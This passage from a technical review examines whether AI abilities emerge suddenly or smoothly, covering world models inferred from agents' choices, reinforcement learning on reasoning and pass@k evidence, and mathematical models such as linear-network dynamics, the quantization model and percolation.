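Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can do rather than from its internals. They prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent chooses between goals can recover a model of its environment, whatever the agent's design. Their theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other
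- the probability of each outcome stays the same over time
- the agent has at least two actions, observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random.

A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. We offer the robot a choice between two goals: that the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or that it opens more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal, so as we raise k from zero, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the average number of openings. If it switches at about 30, the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes. For a true probability P, the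 error of this kind of estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Agent's success, relative to the best possible | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The bound tightens gradually as the agent becomes more competent, and quadrupling n − 1 halves it. The only boundary is at n = 1, where Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about these probabilities. But the theorem guarantees little just past that boundary. At n = 2, the bound allows even a perfect agent's estimate to be off by 0.65, whereas always guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

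The actual error could fall suddenly while staying below a smooth bound, so the bound doesn't prove that learning is smooth. Richens and colleagues also measured the error in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random actions, which let the agents handle longer goals. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

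Real agents are often good at some things and bad at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) develops guarantees for one transition at a time, based on how well the agent handles goals that involve that transition. An agent could have an accurate model of how doors work and a poor one of lifts, and it need not learn both at the same time.

Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could explain emergent abilities, because an agent that learns one for some goals could use it for many others. But their theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan. A robot with a stored table of good choices would reveal the same 30 per cent, even if no part of it represented the door. A robot might also represent the door accurately but plan so badly that its choices revealed little.

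*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this gap clearer by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't fully observe their environment. The agents must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, but the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to them. In that case, an optimal agent can make one informed choice at the start and then move at random, and it may reach its goal without being able to detect that it has. An observer could recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's initial choices, but the agent would not be tracking its position the way Beckmann's taxi model does.

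### When the parts of a world model arrive

Few researchers have followed a world model through training. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did so with a transformer trained on short programs that move an agent around a grid. The network received examples of each program's inputs and outputs but not the intermediate states. As training progressed, probes read those intermediate states with increasing accuracy. They also used interventions to separate what the network represented from what the probe had learned to work out. The rising accuracy is evidence that the world model grew over time, though the overall increase could still include short jumps.

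Beckmann and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on timing. They followed a smaller taxi model through one training run. It first learned which moves were legal and which direction led to the destination. It later learned to tell individual intersections apart reliably and use their representations to choose a turn. The share of intersections that the researchers could identify rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, and the model's success on long routes and detours closely followed it. The measure counts an intersection only above a 90 per cent cutoff, which tends to make a rise look sharper, so the smooth curve is fairly good evidence against a sudden jump. But it comes from one run in one artificial world, and another seed might give a different curve.

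Liu and colleagues measured how a simpler spatial map improves with more data. They trained small transformers on one-dimensional waves, with positions divided into V symbols, and fitted the map's error after training on D tokens as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33)

Ten times as much data reduces the error about 14-fold, with no threshold in the fitted range. Doubling the number of symbols requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the representations larger helped only up to about eight dimensions. When data were scarce, the map improved early in training and then got worse as the network overfitted.

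Size also mattered less than data in the taxi models. The largest model learned almost every intersection from random walks, but a model of the same size learned them only 17 per cent as reliably from routes that imitated traffic. A smaller model trained on random walks had as complete a map as the largest one and made fewer illegal moves. A jump between two models on a plot of performance against size could therefore be caused by a difference in their training data.

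Probe accuracy across checkpoints can be hard to interpret when the network generates its own experience. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probing an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, for concepts that depend on its future actions. Because of that dependence, the researchers trained and tested the probes on new games from each checkpoint. A change in accuracy could then come from different games as well as from a better internal model. Even a reliable probe curve wouldn't show when performance improved, because internal and behavioural transitions need not happen together or be equally abrupt, as Barez and colleagues point out.

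All these experiments concern models that a network learns during training. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, argue that researchers should also test how quickly an AI system can build a model of an unfamiliar environment. They propose games whose rules, object properties or aims are hidden or can change, so a player has to discover them with a limited number of actions. The tests would measure the learning process as well as the final score.

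Ying and colleagues distinguish a model of one environment from more abstract knowledge that helps build such models. In the video game *Super Mario*, a player who learns what a mushroom does on one level can use that knowledge on the next. Someone who has mastered one such game also tends to learn another faster. This is a form of meta-learning, and it could improve gradually during training even if the player still worked out a rule suddenly in each new game. The paper proposes tests, so it doesn't yet show how suddenly AI systems acquire either kind of knowledge.

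In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide world models into three levels of ability. A predictor estimates the next state, a simulator works out the results of a series of actions, and an evolver revises its own model when its predictions fail. They argue that revising a model is qualitatively different from running a simulation with it. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the ability to revise arrives suddenly. A useful simulator, though, could seem to appear suddenly even if single predictions improved smoothly, because small errors build up over a long simulation.

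## Whether reinforcement learning on reasoning creates new abilities

Reasoning models are the best-known recent candidate for a regime shift. Measures of AI capability rose faster around the time these models arrived, and the models visibly work differently, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. Developers encourage this behaviour through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more reliably.

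### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model learns from its own answers instead of from text that people wrote. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and training makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely.

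A common version of the method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each answer accordingly. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes answering correctly before it is trained.

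### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model, with no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew steadily longer over training, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. The paper also describes an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often while reconsidering its work.

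The training curves show another jump at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply, so a sudden gain can come simply from letting the model write longer answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" and went back over its work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did this more often, but answers with more self-correction were not necessarily more accurate. They also found a flaw in GRPO that could explain some of the growth in answer length. GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by its length, which penalizes long wrong answers less heavily per token than short ones. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong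 answer of 1,000.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often many open models use the word "wait" over the course of training. It examines 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 models. In OLMo-3, "wait" became common during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to 13 uses per thousand tokens.

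Counting "wait" is therefore a poor way to detect a new method of reasoning. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of an "aha moment" for a given problem. Earlier checkpoints must have failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy partway through an answer. At the new checkpoint, answers that change strategy must be right more often than answers in general.

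Some large gains also come from restoring abilities that the prompt format had suppressed. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 69 per cent of questions correctly on one mathematics test when they gave it only the question, and none when they put the question in DeepSeek's prompt template. Training that started with that template could gain many points just by recovering this lost performance.

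### How far this resembles learning to learn

Reinforcement learning on reasoning resembles meta-learning, with training as the outer loop and the model's work on a new problem as the inner loop. A habit of trying, checking and correcting helps the model with problems it has never seen, just as a learning procedure acquired through meta-learning helps with new tasks.

But in-context learning draws on new information in the prompt, such as the correct labels for some images, while a reasoning model working alone receives none after the question. It therefore has to judge its own attempts, and a mistaken check can lead it away from a correct answer. It also doesn't carry what it worked out over to the next problem unless the earlier work is still in its prompt. The model's inner loop is closer to a learned search than to learning, though it is more like learning when the model can run a program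 and read the result.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed such a search directly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small transformers on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. In the two training runs whose search they examined, the models learned to consider more and better moves but not to look further ahead. They still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

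### What repeated attempts reveal

To find out whether an ability was already present, researchers give the base model many attempts at each question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions of three kinds, and training changes the chance of success per attempt as follows:

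| Questions | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 50% | 95% |
| 30 hard | 5% | 60% |
| 30 very hard | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1** | 21.5% | 56% |
| **Pass@16** | 57% | 70% |
| **Pass@256** | 70% | 70% |

Training more than doubles pass@1, but pass@256 stays the same because the base model could already solve the same 70 questions with enough attempts. With 16 attempts, the base model does about as well as the trained model does with one. Training can also reduce pass@256. If the chance of success on ten of the hard questions fell to 0.01 per cent instead of rising, pass@256 would drop to about 60 per cent, while pass@1 would still reach 50 per cent.

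Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In one training run they tracked, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

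Lucky guesses could produce such results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. In one set of 25 very hard questions that the base model had answered correctly, it had reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger model, did raise success at large k.

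This is good evidence that much of the gain in those models was sharpening, meaning that training shifted probability towards solutions already available. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do nothing else, because most of the models had trained on familiar kinds of problems. The conclusion also depends on what counts as having an ability. A model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@256 of about 63 per cent, but someone who couldn't check its answers couldn't rely on it.

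The choice of k may also explain some apparent disagreements. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that training raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points and presents this as strong evidence that training does more than rerank existing answers. But in the invented example, pass@16 rises by 13 points even though the model can't solve any new questions.

### When the base model never succeeds

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs are too short. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer and reported that it could solve some puzzles on which its base model did poorly. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested the ProRL model separately and found that, overall, its losses outweighed its gains. The model had gained access to solutions on some tasks, including a graph-colouring puzzle, but had lost access to solutions on others, such as questions about family relationships.

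A stronger test uses problems that the base model can't solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts per problem.

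Rewarding only fully correct programs taught this model nothing, so Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then rewarded only full success. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

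How often the model earns a reward can explain much of this shape. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in total. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the model produces a correct program about once every 13 steps. At 1 per cent, it produces about eight per step, and at 10 per cent about 77. Each improvement gives the model more successes to learn from, so progress speeds up. The new method could therefore develop gradually while the reward stays near zero. The reward is also all-or-nothing, so it does not reflect any improvement in programs that still fail a test.

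Sun and colleagues call the climb grokking, but before it began, the model failed nearly all of its training problems, unlike the networks that grokked arithmetic.

The result is strong evidence against the view that training can only select from solutions the base model readily produces, but it doesn't show that the same method works on every problem. On a harder family of problems from the same game, partial credit never led to a correct program. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods, including two that gave credit for intermediate steps, left the success rate at zero on a task the base model never solved. On an easier version, which the base model solved about 20 per cent of the time, all the methods the paper tested worked.

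### Experiments that control pretraining

For most language models, nobody outside the developer knows which solutions appeared in the training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining small models on data they generate themselves. These experiments, most of them from 2026, suggest that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has into new procedures, but rarely adds a skill the model lacks.

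In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on such problems but never pass@128. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones with 15 to 20. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky final answers don't explain the gain. In another experiment, reinforcement learning carried skills over to a different kind of story when 1 per cent of the pretraining data had used it, but not when 0.1 per cent or less had.

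The chess models show both sharpening and discovery in the same training run. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This pattern helps explain why pass@1 rose much more than pass@16. Shen and colleagues could also predict performance after reinforcement learning from the pretraining loss, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.99. Smooth pretraining curves can therefore still predict ability after reasoning training.

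*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a new procedure. The researchers trained a small transformer on rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, writing out every step would exceed this limit, and the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

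The model learned to combine steps. For example, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", so the model learned to replace "bae" with "a" directly. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check that such shortcuts were valid. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at about 12,500. This regime shift in the model's written working was gradual.

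The space restriction made the problems impossible by the model's usual method, so with more room the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The new ability is a shorter procedure, which doesn't necessarily let the model solve problems it couldn't have solved with unlimited space. However, a similar experiment on logic circuits with a 4-billion-parameter language model suggests that the procedures can be general. In 7 of 9 cases, that model correctly applied a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

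Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates having the parts of a solution from being able to put them together. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 52719 into 27195 and then 57195. Qu gave copies of several small models different preparation, then trained them all in the same way to carry out sequences of two to four operations. For one model, Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

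| Preparation | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Although the model was nearly perfect at each operation, it learned nothing from reinforcement learning because it never produced a complete solution to reward. With 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning improved both measures. With 300, the model could solve most problems before reinforcement learning, and the gain was larger at pass@1, as in Yue and colleagues' results. A second model also learned nothing from the two separate operations, but a third improved. The third model had scored zero on the test problems, but Qu later found that it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems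 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes may have been enough to start learning.

Other work supports the sharpening view. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained probes to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model. The probes did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints of the model's reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model didn't get better at representing mistakes, but it may still have learned a new way of combining steps.

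*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from a small share of tokens. When the researchers let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's choice at about 4 per cent of positions, they recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps. But if those few tokens determine which method to try, choosing them well could be the ability the base model lacked.

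### Telling a new ability from a latent one

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by sharpening a model's skill at the smaller tasks that make them up. Suppose a solution takes 20 independent steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is only 0.02 per cent. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the solution 12 per cent of the time, and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. This counts as a new ability by the usual test, although training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

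Researchers who claim that an ability is new therefore need to report how many attempts the base model had, how long its answers could be and which prompt it received. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a question could still have a success rate of about 0.3 per cent. Researchers also need to test the component skills separately, although these tests can miss skills too. For example, some of Qu's models used the second operation correctly inside longer solutions but failed when asked to perform it alone.

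A general procedure should also work on cases that training never rewarded. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It successfully combined skills it had practised separately, such as handling a moving box and handling gravity, in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. But it almost never solved problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

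None of these tests shows directly whether the trained model uses a mechanism its base model already had. Researchers could check by copying internal activity from the trained model into the base model, much as others imposed attention patterns on earlier Pythia checkpoints. If changing a few attention patterns let the base model solve the problem, it probably already had most of the mechanism and lacked only the attention patterns needed to use it. If the base model needed new weights in many layers, the case for a new mechanism would be stronger.

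## Mathematical models that produce both smooth curves and sudden steps

In many of these experiments, networks gained individual skills abruptly while their average loss fell smoothly. Mathematical models simple enough to solve on paper show how both can happen in the same network. Zhao warns that several incompatible idealised models may fit the same phenomenon in deep learning, so a model that reproduces a jump doesn't necessarily explain the jumps in real networks.

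### Learning one component at a time

A network is linear if its layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. An extra linear layer doesn't let the network represent anything new, because two such multiplications in a row amount to one, but it does change how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

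In the smallest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and the correct overall factor is s. Training reduces the squared error (s − w₁w₂)², and it changes each weight in proportion to the other one:

τ·dw₁/dt = w₂·(s − w₁w₂)

τ·dw₂/dt = w₁·(s − w₁w₂)

Here τ sets the time scale. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product a = w₁w₂ follows

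τ·da/dt = 2a·(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is tiny, and slow at the end because little error remains. With a starting value of a₀, the solution is an S-curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A network with a single weight would follow τ·da/dt = s − a, so it would learn fastest at the start. The initial plateau therefore comes from the second layer.

A larger linear network learns many components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and s measures the strength of the link. In data about living things, a strong component might separate animals from plants and a weaker one dogs from cats. A component is half learned at

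t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1)

which is roughly proportional to 1/s. The table follows two components with strengths 4 and 1, for τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001:

| Time | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 17.0 |
| 1 | 43% | 1% | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.06 |

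The error drops, almost stops falling between times 1.5 and 2, and drops again. With many components of graded strength, these steps merge into a smooth curve. If the kth component has strength 1/k, learning it takes a time roughly proportional to k. Once the network has learned the first n components, the remaining error is the sum of 1/k² over the rest, or about 1/n. The total error therefore falls roughly as 1/t, although each component follows its own S-curve.

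How sudden each rise looks depends on the starting weights. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2.2·τ/s for any a₀, but a smaller a₀ delays it. Making a₀ a thousand times smaller doubles the weaker component's delay, from 3.5 to 6.9, so the same rise takes up less of the plot.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, equal weights in the two layers, and starting weights that keep the components from interfering with each other. Its curves were still a reasonably good match for simulations that started from small random weights, and for a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues expect the match with the nonlinear network to depend on the problem. The same equation governs a component before, during and after its rise, so the model produces sharp steps without a regime shift.

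### How abstract a concept becomes

Similar mathematics can describe how an abstraction forms. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the network's average internal activity for red circles from its average for red squares gives a direction that represents shape for red objects. Blue objects give a second direction. The abstraction score A is the cosine of the angle between the two. When A is 1, the directions are parallel, and a probe trained to tell red squares from red circles tends to work on blue ones too. Abstraction in this sense is narrower than a general rule, but researchers can measure it at every step of training.

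The score falls below 1 if the network also represents an interaction of shape and colour, which groups red squares with blue circles. If ν is the strength of this interaction relative to shape, then

A = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

For a network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that A ends at

A_final = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio in the inputs and in the target outputs. With ν_x = 0.4 and ν_y = 0.1, the final score is 0.67, whatever the size of the starting weights.

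The size of the starting weights determines how high A rises during training. While the weights are tiny, both parts of the representation grow exponentially, and shape grows faster as long as ν_x·ν_y is below 1. The interaction therefore shrinks relative to shape, and A approaches 1. Later the growth of shape slows, the interaction catches up, and A falls back to its final value. Smaller starting weights prolong the exponential phase, so A gets closer to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale. With very large starting weights, A barely exceeds its final value.

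A representation can therefore be more abstract partway through training than at the end, so a researcher who probed only a middle checkpoint could mistake a temporary state for a permanent one. Depth raises the final score gradually. In the same example, A_final rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with nine, without a threshold in between.

These solutions assume linear layers, a symmetrical set of two concepts, and an output layer that adjusts instantly. Two predictions still held in small image networks that broke these assumptions. Over 20 seeds, smaller starting weights gave a higher peak, and deeper networks ended with a higher score. The widely used ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, has a larger effect. Clean labels guarantee perfect abstraction in the linear network but not in one with ReLU.

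### Many small steps in one smooth loss

Language involves far more than two concepts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. They make three assumptions:

- a model has either learned a quantum completely or not at all
- it learns the most frequently used quanta first
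- the share of predictions that use the kth quantum is p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ, where ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose also that each prediction uses one quantum, and that lacking it adds a fixed amount d to the loss on that prediction. After a model has learned n quanta, its loss above the floor is

d·(sum of p_k over k > n) ≈ (d/ζ)·∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk, from n to infinity = (d/(αζ))·n^(−α)

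This power law consists entirely of jumps. With α = 1, about 5.8 per cent of the original excess loss remains after 10 quanta are learned, and 0.6 per cent after 100. Learning the hundredth quantum adds a complete skill all at once but removes only 0.006 per cent of the original excess loss, far too little to see on a plot of total loss.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, then a model trained on D examples of text can learn every quantum whose p_k is above some multiple of 1/D. So n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

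Michaud and colleagues tested this with a small network that learned 500 parity tasks of the kind described earlier together, with α set to 0.4. Part of each input identified the task. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss followed a power law. The theory's exponents were less accurate. A task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten, so the loss fell faster with training than predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually predicts the effect of network size well but underestimates the effect of training steps.

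The power law does not require the quanta to be all-or-nothing. If the loss on quantum k instead falls gradually, as some function f of the number of relevant examples, D·p_k, then the excess loss is the sum of p_k·f(D·p_k). When D grows by a factor of 2^(α+1), quantum 2k has had as many examples as quantum k had before. The same pattern of losses now appears twice as far down the list, spread over twice as many quanta, each used 2^(α+1) times less often. The excess loss therefore shrinks by a factor of 2^α, as it does for all-or-nothing quanta. This result holds for any f that falls quickly enough.

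The power law therefore doesn't show whether skills are discrete or gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar list of subtasks from a mathematical model of the data, and suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

Models can't do some tasks until they have learned the last of several skills. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on pictures that differed from one basic shape in at most one of three properties (form, colour and size). They then asked for a small blue triangle, which differed in all three. The models abruptly began to produce it at around the 40th pass through the training data. They had learned form and size much earlier, and colour was the last property they learned.

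To explain this, Okawa and colleagues suppose that a model acquires each skill with probability p at every training step, independently of the others, and never forgets it. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For p = 0.01:

| Steps | 1 skill | All of 5 skills | All of 50 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 0.1% |
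| 400 | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| 600 | 100% | 99% | 89% |

The combined ability arrives late, but whether it also arrives quickly depends on the time axis. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 219 steps for one skill, 286 for five and 305 for fifty, so combining more skills does not make the rise quicker on an ordinary axis. It does make the rise much steeper on a logarithmic axis, because the number of steps needed to reach 90 per cent is 22 times the number needed to reach 10 per cent for one skill, four times for five and only twice for fifty.

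The arithmetic is the same as in the p^L argument, where strict grading multiplies the chances of getting each token right. The difference is whether partial success has any value. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the readings of three probes, one per property. When they scored each property separately, the jump became a smooth rise. They consider the smooth version misleading, much as Wei does for partly correct sums, but the choice of metric doesn't settle what the mechanism is.

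Testing the component skills separately can help show whether a jump reflects a new mechanism. If success on the whole task matches the product of the separate success rates, the jump can be explained by the task requiring all the skills together, without a new mechanism. If the network performs each part almost perfectly but still fails the whole task, it lacks a way of combining them. Qu's small model lacked one when it could carry out each of two operations but never the two in sequence. Later acquiring a procedure that joined them would be a real regime shift. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) models a stronger dependence, in which a network can't acquire an advanced skill until it has learned every prerequisite.

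But combining skills doesn't always cause a long delay. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, suppose that understanding any piece of text takes a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on questions about the text track its loss above the floor. They also assume a scaling law in which the floor is 1.61 and increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the loss above it. That increase would lower a model's loss only from 2.0 to about 1.8, but it would also roughly halve the model's avoidable mistakes.

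From these assumptions, Arora and Goyal prove that competence on groups of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills. This is partly because they measure a single skill on texts that also need other skills, so failures of those other skills already count against it. In Okawa's formula each skill is separate, and competence on groups lags far behind. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually.

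The result also implies that a model can handle combinations of skills that were absent from its training text. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10^14 groups of four, far too many for the training text to cover. A model that is competent on even a tenth of them must have learned something more general than the combinations in that text.

### Links that join into one cluster

Percolation theory describes how scattered links join into a connected whole, and offers a way to predict when such generalisation begins. Suppose the training text says that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be stoic. A chain of links connects lawyers with being stoic, though the two never appeared together. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a network starts to accept pairs it has never seen once enough of these chains exist.

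Take E entities (such as "lawyer") and K properties (such as "stoic"), and suppose the text has linked each possible pair with probability p. An entity has about p·K properties, and each of those leads to about p·E further entities. Two steps along the links therefore reach about p²·E·K new entities. If this number is below 1, the chains die out and the words stay in small clusters. If it is above 1, the chains keep spreading. The threshold is

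p_c = 1/√(E·K)

which corresponds to √(E·K) linked pairs. For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs are enough. Just past the threshold, the share of words in the largest cluster grows continuously from zero, like the magnetisation of cooling iron, and the bend sharpens as the number of words increases.

Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on newly generated sentences from an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes. The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects jumped from nearly zero to perfect, and the loss dropped at the same time. Its scores for unscrambling sentences and building sentences around given words rose soon after. Several measures changed together, including continuous ones, so the metric alone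 doesn't explain the jump.

Later the network began to accept unseen pairs of entities and properties. When the researchers varied K, the start of this improvement moved in proportion to √K, as percolation theory predicts. This supports the theory's prediction of how the threshold moves, but doesn't test the predicted number of links. The theory failed to predict when the network would learn to unscramble sentences that depend on these pairs. That point moved in proportion to K^1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when the researchers doubled the number of entities. They can't explain this, but suspect an interaction with other things the network was learning.

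### Solutions that compete

Around 1990, physicists found a learning problem with a first-order transition, like the boiling of water. The problem uses the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs only the sign of the total. Each of the N weights is either +1 or −1, and a "student" perceptron has to work out the weights of a "teacher" perceptron from the teacher's answers to random inputs.

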